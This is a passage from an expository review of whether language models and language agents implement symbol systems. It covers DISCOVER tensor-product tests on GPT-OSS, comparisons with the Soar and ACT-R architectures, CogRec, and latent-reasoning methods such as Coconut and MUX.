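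An edit might succeed just by changing a word's position, without affecting the grammar. To check, the researchers used pairs of sentences in which "popular" moves from fifth word to eighth. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence would work on the other. For sentences like these, swapped edits succeeded at most 7% of the time, while the edits made for them succeeded at least 94% of the time. The contrast was weaker with relative clauses, where swapped edits succeeded up to 61% of the time.

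The researchers could usually change which word filled a place by editing only that word's vector. Moving a word to a different place worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors of the tokens after it. So in GPT-OSS, the identity of a word is fairly local, while the structure of the sentence is spread over many tokens.

### Pairings the equation has not met

A good fit does not by itself prove that a network combines fillers with roles systematically. McCoy and colleagues built a network with an unrelated random vector for every pairing of a letter with a position. The equation fitted that network well too, because an equation with enough capacity can fit each pairing separately.

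They therefore hid some pairings while fitting the equation. For instance, the fitting data might leave out C in third place but include C elsewhere and other letters in third place. If the network under study combines letters and positions in a regular way, the equation can predict the missing vector. If it doesn't, the equation can only guess which leftover letter goes in which leftover place, and with two hidden pairings a guess is right half the time. The equation failed completely on the network with random vectors, as it should, and did much better than guessing on almost all the trained networks.

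The table gives results for GPT-OSS with two hidden pairings. These results may be slightly inflated because they come from the examples the researchers used to tune the method.

| Domain | Task | Accuracy with two hidden pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 | 43% |
| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows from two premises | 94% |
| Code | Give the output of a short Python function that edits a list | 100% |
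| Language | Turn an active sentence into a passive one | 100% |
| Language | Put a past-tense sentence into the present | 100% |
| Language | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | 100% |

Arithmetic, the most obviously symbolic of these domains, is the exception. McCoy and colleagues say that noise could cause a failure here, but the evidence for systematic structure is still weakest for arithmetic problems such as 47 × 38. Their problems also used only whole numbers from −9 to 9.

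Networks with such orderly representations often fail on new combinations. In earlier experiments, networks that had met "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly vectors only for the combinations it has met in training. The test hid some pairings from the equation but not from the language model, so it shows regularity only in what the model has learned. It does not provide the guarantee Fodor and Pylyshyn demand, that this regularity will extend to new cases.

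### Approximate symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network could match a symbol system only by implementing one. The opposite view is that, given the success of networks, cognitive science does not need symbols. McCoy and colleagues reject both and favour limitivism, which Smolensky put forward in 1988. On this view, networks come close to being symbol systems, as a curve approaches a limit, but do not become them. GPT-OSS responded correctly to about nine in ten edits, whereas a true symbol system would have responded correctly to all of them.

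The shortfall might be noise, or it might help the network combine rules with the looser, statistical judgement needed to use language or to conclude that Fred won't buy a newspaper on Christmas Day. The experiments can't show which, because a short conventional program could perform every task perfectly.

### Do networks need symbols at all?

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that the human mind must contain symbols. Psychologists inferred that people think in symbols from the way they combine familiar ideas, produce new sentences and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do all of this to a considerable degree. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training text. If a network can do these things without built-in symbols,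 the behaviour is no longer good evidence that people have them.

Griffiths and colleagues still give symbols a role at Marr's top level, the description of the problem to be solved. Language models learn from text, mathematics and computer code, which are all products of symbolic systems. We can explain why a model answers 1,786 by saying that it approximates arithmetic, without assuming that it carries out the steps internally. They argue that showing symbols are also part of the procedure would require new kinds of evidence or a better understanding of how networks might implement symbols. R. Thomas McCoy co-wrote both papers, and the experiments with DISCOVER provide the kind of evidence that Griffiths and colleagues had asked for.

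Griffiths and colleagues also review evidence from studies of mechanisms inside language models. Some attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, specialise in copying tokens, largely regardless of what they are. This resembles the machine that writes P after "P and Q", whatever P may be. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", copying heads work with components that detect the repeated name and others that suppress it, so the model continues with "Mary". But this mechanism breaks down after small changes in grammar that would not confuse a reader. Researchers have also extracted vectors that act like instructions. Inserting one into a new context can make a model produce the antonym of each word it reads.

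A network can also process symbols exactly if someone builds it to do so. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) hand-built a modified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A language model shown one example can often apply its pattern to new material. Given "the program was translated by a compiler" together with "translated(a compiler, the program)", it can turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased(a small black cat, my big dog)". They wanted their network to do this with strings of random symbols too, where knowledge of English doesn't help.

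Their design begins with a production system, a program made of rules. Each rule has a condition, which checks whether certain variables have certain values, and an action, which writes values into variables. One compiler translates the rules into instructions for a simpler symbolic machine, and another translates those instructions into the network's weights. The result satisfies Newell's requirement that a level be both defined in its own terms and constructed from the level below. Smolensky and colleagues say that this shows how a network could process symbols, and that how trained models do it remains an open question.

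### From representations to operations

McCoy and colleagues studied representations in trained models, but a symbol system also needs operations that respond to form. One network could reverse a pair of letters by swapping the two entries of the pair's vector, whatever they are, so that [3, 1] becomes [1, 3]. Another could swap them only when the first entry is greater than 2, so that it reverses CA but leaves AB as it is. Both networks represent pairs by the same tensor products, but only the first follows a rule about order alone.

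McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this limit, comparing their work to describing the structure of a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow. Their equation takes each token's role as an input, and the roles come from parsing rules that the researchers wrote for each task. The equation therefore doesn't explain how GPT-OSS works out which noun an adjective modifies. It could also fit well and still contain more structure than the network does. For example, an equation that counts positions from both ends would still fit a network that counts only from the left.

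The equation leaves much of the arithmetic task unexplained. For 7 + −6 × 3, it adds a separate contribution from each token, so it cannot multiply 6 by 3. When GPT-OSS still answers −11, the multiplication must happen as the network produces its answer, in the part of the computation that the substitution leaves unchanged. That part could follow a rule for multiplication, retrieve a memorised product or combine several rough estimates.

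When the edits changed one constituent, the answer usually changed as it should, so GPT-OSS's later processing depends on the parts of these structures and on their arrangement. This partly meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition for these tasks, but it does not establish that the processes depend on form alone. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* describes a middle position for the human brain, in which some representations are language-like but the computations on them are not digital and respond to much besides grammatical structure. The results for GPT-OSS fit that description at least as well as they fit a classical machine.

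Either way, it is too simple to say that the text contains symbols and the network only numbers. Touretzky's guess that language would force a network to develop a symbolic level looks at least half right. The remaining difference between the two levels is exactness. A written 376 is the same mark wherever it occurs, but its counterpart in the activations is stored in the same numbers as everything else the vector holds, and may be slightly off.

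This finding need not count against the classical view of text. Every filler in the GPT-OSS experiments was a token of the prompt, so the structures inside the network were versions of text it had just read. A machine that executes written reasoning would need such structures to respond to how the parts of a line fit together. A symbol system in its own right would also create new expressions, such as the intermediate result −18 when reducing 7 + −6 × 3 to −11, but the equation did not allow for new expressions.

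## The view that the symbol system is the whole agent, compared with Soar and ACT-R

A language model without a scaffold can only add to its token stream. If it has written 367 where 376 belongs, it can write a correction further down, but the wrong line stays in place. Newell and Simon required a symbol system to have processes that can change or delete any expression, and room for an essentially unlimited number of expressions. An agent program comes closer to meeting both requirements. The model writes a request to change a file, and the scaffold overwrites the old version. The files can also grow far beyond the context window.

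This suggests classifying the model and its scaffold together. The symbol structures are then the agent's files, variables, saved notes and reasoning, and the network is one of the processes that operate on them. Supporters of this view can compare such an agent with older cognitive architectures, which are programs that supply the fixed machinery of a mind, such as its memories and its basic cycle of operation, and leave the knowledge to be added. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) covers 84 of them. Soar and ACT-R are two of the best known.

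### Rules and the order in which they fire

Both architectures are production systems, whose condition-and-action rules go by the name of productions. The idea goes back to the logician Emil Post, who in 1943 described logical systems as rules for rewriting strings of symbols. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, give the example of a system that divides by five. It represents a number as a row of strokes and tries three rules in order of priority:

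1. Replace a star followed by five strokes with a stroke followed by a star.
2. If the row contains a star, stop.
3. Put a star at the front.

When the system starts with eleven strokes, only the third rule applies, so it adds a star. The first rule then applies twice and leaves two strokes followed by the star and one more stroke, which means 2 remainder 1. If the second rule came before the first, the system would stop right after adding the star, with the answer 0 remainder 11. The rules divide correctly only in their original order.

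Sumers and colleagues describe a language model as a probabilistic production system. Given a prompt $X$, every possible continuation $Y_i$ corresponds to a production $X \rightarrow X\,Y_i$, and the model assigns a probability to each. They infer that the methods older architectures used to control productions could also control language models, with the scaffold taking the role that rule order has in the division example.

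The comparison is loose. The condition "a star followed by five strokes" fits infinitely many rows, whereas the condition in $X \rightarrow X\,Y_i$ is one entire prompt, so the formula contains no general rules. A network may treat similar prompts alike, but only experiments like those on altered school problems can show to what extent it does.

### Soar: operators, impasses and chunking

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the early 1980s. Its architecture implements Newell and Simon's idea that problem solving is search. Soar represents a problem as a current state and a set of operators, which are actions that would change the state. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains Soar's cycle with a puzzle in which someone has a 5-litre jug, a 3-litre jug and a water supply, and must end up with exactly one litre in one of the jugs.

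Soar's working memory holds the state as a collection of small statements, such as "the 3-litre jug contains 0 litres". In each cycle, Soar takes in new information and fires every rule whose condition matches working memory. Some rules propose operators, such as filling a jug, emptying it or pouring one jug into the other, and others create preferences among these operators. Soar selects one operator, and further rules apply it by changing working memory. Soar then sends any commands to the outside world and begins the next cycle. In models of human behaviour, selecting and applying an operator represents about 50 milliseconds (Laird, 2022, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*).

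Suppose both jugs are empty and no rule prefers filling one to filling the other. In Soar, this is an impasse. An impasse also occurs when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has selected an operator but has no rules to apply it. In each case Soar creates a substate, a new problem with its own working memory, which records the cause of the impasse and links back to the original state. The same cycle then runs inside the substate, which can have impasses and substates of its own.

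For the jugs, Soar can use the substate to try out each option without committing to it. Filling the small jug first leads to a solution in four moves: fill it, pour it into the large jug, fill it again, and pour until the large jug is full. The last pour moves two litres and leaves one in the small jug. Starting with the large jug takes at least six moves. The substate returns a preference for the small jug, which resolves the impasse, and Soar deletes the substate.

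Soar can also turn the episode into a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces which facts about the original state led to the result and makes them the rule's condition. Here the rule might be to prefer filling the smaller jug when a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug are both empty and the goal is one litre. The next time Soar is in this situation, the rule fires and no impasse arises. The new rule is an expression that Soar has created and can carry out, as Newell and Simon's definition requires.

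### ACT-R: numbers that choose among symbols

The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R to model how people think, including how long they take and what mistakes they make. Its working memory is much smaller than Soar's and consists of a fixed set of buffers for things such as the current goal, what the system perceives and what it has just remembered. Each buffer holds one structured item called a chunk, which is unrelated to Soar's chunking. For instance, the fact 7 × 8 = 56 can be a chunk with one slot for each factor and one for the product.

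Productions match the contents of the buffers, and only one fires at a time. To work out 47 × 8, one production might request the product of 7 and 8 from declarative memory, the long-term store of facts. When the chunk containing 56 arrives in the retrieval buffer, a second production can write the 6 and note the 5 to carry. If several productions match, ACT-R tends to select the one with the highest utility, a number that rises or falls with the rewards that followed the production's earlier uses.

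Retrieving a fact depends on another number, its activation, and the main part of this is base-level activation:

$$B = \ln\Big(\sum_j t_j^{-d}\Big)$$

Here $t_j$ is the time in seconds since the $j$-th use of the fact, and $d$ is a rate of decay, usually 0.5. Suppose a model used 7 × 8 = 56 ten seconds ago and a hundred seconds ago. The two uses contribute $10^{-0.5} \approx 0.316$ and $100^{-0.5} = 0.1$, so

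$$B = \ln(0.316 + 0.1) = \ln(0.416) \approx -0.88$$

If ninety more seconds pass without another use, $B$ falls to about −1.76. In ACT-R's standard equations, retrieval time is proportional to $e^{-B}$ if nothing else contributes to activation, so retrieving the fact would take about 2.4 times as long. Frequent use can make up for age. A fact used five times a hundred seconds ago has a base level of $\ln(0.5) \approx -0.69$, higher than −0.88.

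A chunk's activation in ACT-R also depends on how well it matches the request, how strongly it is linked to the buffers' current contents, and random noise. A request for 7 × 8 can therefore retrieve 7 × 9 = 63 if that wrong fact is active enough, a kind of mistake people also make. With practice, ACT-R can merge two productions that fire in sequence. In this example, a merged production would write the 6 and carry the 5 as soon as 7 × 8 came up, without retrieving the product from memory.

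ACT-R, a leading symbolic theory of the mind, has explicit rules and facts, but continuous quantities determine which rule fires and which fact it retrieves. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a classical system could work this way. So sampling the next token by probability does not disqualify generated text from being part of a symbol system.

But numbers have a larger role in a language model. Researchers often call activation and utility "subsymbolic", a word Laird avoids because it can also refer to the neural machinery that implements symbols. In ACT-R, the activation of −0.88 belongs to a chunk that already exists, whether or not anything retrieves it. A network's activations help produce a line of text rather than label a finished one, and nobody can list the alternatives in advance as one can list ACT-R's matching productions.

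Laird also describes a "wall" between symbols and the numbers attached to them. No rule can read or change an activation, though a model can detect that a memory was slow to retrieve. A chain of thought has a similar wall, because the written tokens don't include their probabilities. A scaffold can avoid this limit by reading the probabilities directly. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, combined a language model's scores for 551 fixed skills with learned estimates of whether each would work to choose its next action.

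### A language agent as a cognitive architecture

Sumers and colleagues organise language agents in the same way. Their framework has four kinds of memory, a set of actions and a decision cycle. In an example based on one of theirs, a customer asks a shop's sales agent for the price of 47 chairs.

Working memory holds the customer's request and whatever else the agent needs in the current cycle. Semantic memory holds facts about the world, such as the chair's $38 price in the catalogue. Episodic memory records past events, including this customer's earlier orders. Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to do things, which a language agent stores in the scaffold's program code and the network's weights.

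Three kinds of action are internal. Retrieval copies information, such as the price of the chair, from long-term memory into working memory. Reasoning uses the model to produce new information, such as a total of $1,786, from what is in working memory. Learning writes to long-term memory, for example by recording the order. External actions, such as sending the customer a quotation, affect the world outside the agent. Sumers and colleagues call these actions grounding.

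In the planning stage of each cycle, the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose one or more actions, evaluate them and select one. It then carries out the action, observes the result and repeats the cycle. This closely resembles Soar's cycle, except that a language model can propose and evaluate actions without handwritten rules. In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, the model proposes and evaluates several partial solutions, while ordinary code stores them and selects which to extend. In a search for two numbers that multiply to 1,786, the code would keep a record of the candidates outside the generated text, which a plain chain of thought does not have.

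In this framework, working memory consists of program variables, not the token stream, and persists from one model call to the next. For each call, the scaffold builds a prompt from some of these variables, then converts the model's output back into variables. The token stream is a temporary working copy, so a reader who looks only at the reasoning in it would miss much of what the agent stores.

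Many programming agents keep part of their long-term memory in text files. The scaffold loads a file at the start of a session or searches it when needed, and the model can request additions and changes. The entries may be instructions from a user or lessons from earlier attempts. Reflexion, an early system of this kind, had a model review its failures and save conclusions such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen" for its next attempt.

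Unlike items in ACT-R's memory, a line in one of these files does not fade, so an outdated instruction remains as readable as a new one until something deletes it. That fits Newell and Simon's requirement that expressions be stable, but it means the scaffold has to select what to show the model. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of characters in a small virtual town, came closer to ACT-R. It scored each character's memories by how recent, important and relevant they were, and retrieved the highest-scoring ones. The importance scores came from the language model, not from a record of how often the character had used a memory.

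The table compares the three systems.

| | Soar | ACT-R | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | A graph of statements about the current state; rules, facts and past episodes | One chunk in each buffer; rules and facts | Variables and prompts; files of notes, facts and past events; program code; network weights |
| What triggers a step | Rules that match working memory propose an operator | A rule matches the buffers | The scaffold's loop calls the model or returns a tool's result |
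| How it resolves conflicts | Preferences and utilities; if they don't settle the matter, an impasse and a substate | Utility and degree of match | The model's probabilities; sometimes scores from code or from further calls of the model |
| What it learns | Rules from substates, utilities, facts and episodes | Rules merged from pairs, utilities, activations and facts | Notes, facts, records and code; sometimes new weights |
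| Where control lies | A fixed cycle, directed by rules in memory | A fixed cycle, directed by rules in memory | The scaffold's code and the model's output, in proportions that vary between agents |

### What current agents have and lack

Mechanisms with similar names can work differently. A saved copy of an agent's state resembles Soar's working memory, and a retry after an error resembles an impasse in Soar, but neither works like its Soar counterpart. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) therefore compares mechanisms by what state each one uses, what triggers it, what it changes and whether the outcome affects later behaviour. It covers ten older architectures, eight families of general agent software and 42 more specialised systems, with a cut-off date of 26 July 2026.

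They graded how fully modern systems implement each older mechanism. The lowest grade was for a shared label, and the highest was for a control policy that changes with experience. For nine of the ten architectures, at least one modern system reached one of the top two grades, which require a trigger that controls what happens next. The exception was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system from the 1970s in which specialised programs worked on a shared set of partial solutions. The grades are provisional because one person assigned them, and each records the best example found. They do not measure how common a mechanism is or whether it improves an agent's performance.

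Memory is one of the stronger areas. Several recent systems learn from results what to store, retrieve or discard. One of them, CURATOR, estimates how much each memory helps, subtracts the harm it does and divides the result by the space it takes up. Fan and Lan did not find ACT-R's combination, in which activation affects both the chance and the speed of retrieval and works alongside a learned utility for actions. Modern systems tend to learn a policy for managing records, whereas ACT-R has a law for how accessible each record is.

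The pieces of Soar's impasse mechanism exist in separate systems. PALADIN matches types of tool error to ways of recovering from them. Shepherd lets an agent branch from a saved point and undo what it did there. Reflexion carries lessons from one attempt to the next. None of the systems Fan and Lan reviewed combines a classified impasse, a protected substate, a result returned in a fixed form and a new rule compiled from the conditions that mattered.

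Suppose a programming agent's tests fail until it rebuilds the database, and it saves the note "rebuild the database before running tests". Soar would derive the conditions of a new rule from the facts that led to the solution. The agent's note contains only the conditions the model wrote down, so a later session may follow it in a project where rebuilding the database deletes important data.

Fan and Lan suggest three reasons for such gaps. Agent software divides memory, tools and error handling among components that engineers design to be replaceable, so no single component controls how they connect. The effect of a natural-language note also depends on how the model later reads it. Finally, current evaluations reward what a single component does, such as a memory system's retrieval, more readily than how well the components work together. But one combination they had expected to be missing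 does exist. GraSP, a system for choosing and combining skills, uses past success to estimate how reliable its skills are, checks each step against stated conditions, attempts limited repairs and makes a new plan if they fail.

### Joining a language model to Soar

Some researchers connect a language model to Soar instead of comparing the two. *CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends films and businesses, in which Soar makes the decisions and the language model DeepSeek-V3 supplies knowledge. The model first writes about 500 if-then rules for each dataset. Soar then runs on these rules until it reaches an impasse, such as a tie between *Dune* and *The Godfather*. At that point it sends the model a structured description of the problem, with a prompt to choose one and give numbered reasons.

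A program converts the model's reply into conditions and an action, and Soar stores a general version as a new rule. For example, if the model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk and the film is cyberpunk, the new rule proposes any candidate film in a genre the user likes. Variables replace the specific film and genre, so the rule also applies to films and genres that weren't in the reply.

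The researchers tested how often the item a user chose next appeared among the system's top ten recommendations:

| System | MovieLens films | Amazon films | Yelp businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar alone | 5.1% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 29.0% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT4Rec, the strongest rival | 29.6% | 32.6% | 21.1% |
| CogRec | 31.2% | 34.0% | 22.5% |

CogRec beat the model alone by about two percentage points on each dataset. Its huge lead over Soar alone is much less informative, because that version had only about 20 handwritten rules and could not learn. A fairer comparison would have given Soar the 500 rules the model wrote and turned off further learning. In the closest test Hu and colleagues ran, CogRec kept the rules and the model's advice but could not learn new rules, and its performance fell almost to that of the model alone. CogRec also consulted the model less often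 as it gained rules.

Hu and colleagues present CogRec's record of its decisions as more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. That holds for the rules Soar fired, but the conditions of a learned rule come from the reasons the language model gave, not from a trace of how it reached its answer. Ordinary chunking traces dependencies inside Soar's own substate and cannot trace those inside a network. If the model's stated reasons were a rationalisation, CogRec would turn them into a permanent rule.

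Yuan and colleagues had language models write Soar programs. One model call turns a description of a problem into Soar rules, Soar runs them, and another call examines the results and suggests improvements. On water-jug puzzles, with models from the Gemini and Qwen families, more than 86% of attempts produced working rules. The improved rules solved the puzzles in an average of 1.98 times the minimum number of decision cycles.

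The models had a good deal of help from their reference library, which included Soar's official tutorials, with sample rules for the same puzzle, and a complete working solution as a starting point. The experiment shows that a language model can write and improve rules that a classical architecture executes exactly, but not that the method works on problems without a ready-made example.

### Whose symbols are they?

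One objection is that the symbolic part of an agent is just the programmer's code. A short loop that saved a weather simulation's forecasts to files would also have stable, modifiable expressions, but nobody would conclude anything about weather from that. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that Laird made a similar distinction. He held that general toolkits for building agents are not cognitive architectures, because an architecture must develop over time and use its knowledge efficiently in new tasks.

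Taken strictly, though, the objection would also apply to Soar, whose programmers wrote its decision cycle and usually its first rules. Soar is more than their code because its behaviour also depends on rules it has formed itself. Language agents can be judged by the same standard, according to how much of what they run they wrote themselves.

Some agents depend a great deal on symbol structures that nobody wrote by hand. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, had a language model write small programs, tested them in the game and saved those that worked. The program for fighting a zombie could call the one for making a stone sword. A programmer wrote Voyager's outer loop, but the language model wrote its library of skills, which grew as it played. Voyager did worse without this library. CogRec's result without rule learning, if it holds up, is evidence of the same kind.

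Agents can also help design their own control code. Fan and Lan discuss two systems, ADAS and AFlow, that write candidate agent designs as programs, test them and search for better ones. Both systems do this between trials and do not change their method during a task. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues against leaving design entirely to such searches, because people would lose designs they can interpret and decades of knowledge about which designs suit which problems. People would supply more of the symbolic organisation of an agent built on that advice, though not the contents of its memory.

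The objection is strongest against agents that store only prose. Soar applies a rule for jugs in the same way whenever its condition holds. The sentence "fill the smaller jug first" in a memory file has no effect until the scaffold puts it in a prompt, and then its effect depends on the network. In such an agent, the programmer's code performs exact operations like saving, copying and deleting text, and the model interprets the text. Sumers and colleagues recommend keeping the code to a minimum and using it for general procedures that make up for a model's weaknesses. An agent built on that advice has only a thin layer of symbolic code, which may shrink as models improve.

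Code written by the model is different, because an interpreter executes it exactly. An agent that writes a program, saves it and runs it again next week has created an expression for a process it can perform, and its later behaviour depends on that expression. This is the best case for treating the whole agent as the symbol system, provided the interpreter counts as part of the agent.

The answer depends partly on where one draws the agent's boundary. Sumers and colleagues propose drawing it according to what the agent controls and how closely the parts depend on each other. Wikipedia is outside the agent because other people can change it, but a private copy that only the agent can edit could count as its memory. Similarly, running code to multiply 47 by 38 is internal reasoning if the agent uses its own virtual machine, but an external action if it sends the code to someone else's server.

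## The view that reasoning does not need sampled tokens

An agent that saves a program has to write it in discrete symbols, because an interpreter can't run an approximate instruction. But when a model works out 47 × 38 on its own, only the model uses the intermediate results, so they don't have to be written as text. Some researchers therefore train models to carry vectors from one step to the next and produce text only for the answer, which is usually called latent reasoning. If latent reasoning can match written reasoning, a theory of how language models reason may not need the written symbols.

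### What a token leaves behind

An ordinary forward pass ends with a vector at the newest position, which researchers call the last hidden state. After the code selects a token, the next pass receives only that token's own vector as its newest input, without the other information in the last hidden state or the probabilities.

Later passes can still use the activations at earlier positions, so the loss is less drastic than it sounds. But each layer can use only what earlier positions had computed before that layer. The tenth layer can use their results from the first nine, while the first layer can use only their input vectors. A result that took all the layers to compute can therefore be processed by the first layer only as a token.

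A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each, has room for 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Its usable capacity is much smaller, because a network responds almost identically to vectors that differ only in their last digits. Like the key-value cache, the vector also only saves computation, since the network could compute it again from its input. But tokens usually carry far less than 16.6 bits too. If the network gives "376" a probability of 0.97, selecting that token resolves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty.

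The best-known case for reasoning without sampled tokens comes from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They point out that a model spends nearly the same computation on every token, although most tokens in a chain of thought only keep the prose fluent and a few require difficult planning. They also cite brain scans in which the regions that handle language stay largely inactive while people reason. The argument from brain scans is weaker, because a language model, unlike a person, learned whatever reasoning it has from text.

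### Coconut

Hao and colleagues called their method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. The network produces a last hidden state, $h_1$, as usual, but the code skips choosing a token and uses $h_1$ itself as the next input, where a token's vector would normally go. The next pass produces $h_2$, which becomes the input after that. After a fixed number of these steps, a second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes its answer. The vectors stay in the context, so later passes can use all of them.

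A model doesn't know how to use such inputs, so training introduces them gradually. Suppose a training example contains the three lines of working for 47 × 38. At first the model trains on all three. In the next stage, two vectors replace the line 47 × 30 = 1,410, and the model must write the remaining lines without it. A later stage also replaces 47 × 8 = 376, and by the end the model goes from the question through six vectors to 1,786. Training scores only the remaining text, so the vectors don't have to encode the deleted lines as long as they help the model produce what comes next. Because the model selects no tokens between the vectors, training can trace an error in the answer back through every vector and adjust them all.

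Hao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using three sets of problems. GSM8k covers school mathematics. ProntoQA and ProsQA require deductions about invented categories such as "yumpus" and "rempus", and ProsQA has more dead ends. The controls kept the gradual training but replaced the vectors with meaningless pause markers or left them out.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
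|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Gradual training, pause markers | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Gradual training, nothing in their place | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without gradual training | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

On GSM8k, Coconut scored twice as high as a model that answers immediately, but almost nine points below a model that writes out its steps. It used about a third as many tokens as the model that writes out its steps, counting each vector as one token. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written steps by nearly 20 points, but so did controls trained on the same schedule without the vectors, so the gain must come from the training schedule. Hao and colleagues accept that computing power may not be what limits a model on the two deduction tasks.

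Hao and colleagues also looked inside the latent steps by cutting them short and making the model continue in words. In one ProsQA problem, after one vector, the model's most probable next category was "lempus", at 0.33. After two vectors, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which can be reached only through a different category, "grimpus". The model had kept a less probable option open, whereas writing out the step would have committed it to one. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, in which a program explores every option at one depth before going deeper. The probabilities suggest that a vector can hold several candidates. But the model scored almost as well with pause markers, so it did not need the vectors for its search.

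The last row of the table is a problem for the larger claim that language is dispensable, because the model learned nothing useful from its vectors when it had no written reasoning to imitate and gradually drop.

### Keeping vectors close to words

*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (Liu, Min and Cheng, 2026) compared Coconut with written reasoning on Llama models, using four sets of mathematics problems. At 3 billion parameters, Coconut averaged 50.3% and written reasoning 50.5%. At 8 billion, Coconut fell to 41.5%, while written reasoning rose to 61.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute Coconut's weakness on the larger model to feeding the last hidden state back into the network's first layer, which has learned to process token vectors from a different region of the space.

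Their remedy mixes the hidden state $h$ with an average of the token vectors $E(w)$, weighted by the probabilities $p(w)$ that the network gave them:

$$z = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\sum_w p(w)\,E(w)$$

After "47 × 8 =", the average would be mostly the vector for "376" with a little of "366". A smaller $\alpha$ keeps the mixture closer to the region that token vectors span. With this change the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3%, well above written reasoning, and 23.5 points less without it. But the model also writes ordinary text and inserts latent steps only where it is unsure of the next token. The written baseline also looks weak. It solved 49.5% of GSM8K problems, while a Llama model of the same size solved 71.7% with written steps in a rival experiment that trained on reasoning from GPT-4.

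Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *MUX*, training each vector to stand for a whole stretch of written reasoning. Take the five tokens of "3 + 3 = 6". MUX gives the first token a weight of 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on, and divides each weight by their sum, 4.0951. The token "3" occurs first and third, so its share is (1 + 0.81) / 4.0951 ≈ 0.442. No other set of positions adds up to that share, so the shares alone determine the order of the tokens. With equal weights, "3" would have a share of 0.4 wherever it occurred. During training, each vector has to produce the shares for its stretch when the network converts it to probabilities in the usual way. Afterwards the model feeds the vectors straight back in as input, as Coconut does.

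The scheme gives a much lower estimate of capacity than the nominal 65,536 bits. The longest stretch in the experiments was 11 tokens, which is at most about 183 bits, or 0.3% of the nominal figure.

MUX beat the other latent methods, including Coconut and CODI, in all 32 comparisons. CODI trains a model's vectors to match those of a model that writes out its steps, according to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026). MUX beat written reasoning in 15 of the 32 comparisons. On GSM8K itself, MUX scored 48.1% with GPT-2 and written reasoning scored 44.1%, but MUX lost with the two largest models, by 65.0% to 71.5% at 3 billion parameters and 68.1% to 71.7% at 8 billion. All its wins with those two models came on other, often easier, problem sets.

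MUX did best on problems that need search. In one, the task is to find the smallest non-negative total that can be made by putting a plus or minus sign before each number in a list. For 5, 3 and 4, the first two numbers give partial totals of 8, 2, −2 and −8. Adding 4 to each or subtracting it gives eight totals, and the smallest non-negative one is 2. A written chain must list these totals one after another, but Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that one vector per number can carry the whole set. Their model solved 99.6% of such problems, against 84.6% with written steps. The proof shows that suitable vectors exist, and the score suggests that the model learns something like them.

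*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) moves further from the vocabulary. Its method, Soft Latent Thinking, builds on soft thinking, an earlier idea that feeds back a weighted average of all the token vectors. Soft Latent Thinking replaces the roughly 150,000 vocabulary items with 12,000 to 25,000 learned vectors. These start as copies of the most common tokens in mathematical text and change during reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers. Random noise in the weights makes the model's attempts differ.

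The paper's abstract reports gains at every number of attempts, but the detailed results don't support that. With one attempt per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 57.3% on five mathematics tests, while the same model averaged 61.3% after reinforcement learning with ordinary tokens. With 32 attempts, at least one was right for 86.2% of problems, compared with 82.4% for the model trained with ordinary tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The gain at 32 attempts is useful only if something can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Skipping the vocabulary made generation only about 5% faster, because the rest of the network still has to run at every step.

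### Looping the layers

Another group of methods keeps the tokens but makes the network compute for longer before it selects one. *Solve the Loop* (2026) gives the general form. A first block of layers turns the tokens into a representation $\tilde{x}$, a middle block runs repeatedly on its own output,

$$h_{t+1} = R(h_t, \tilde{x})$$

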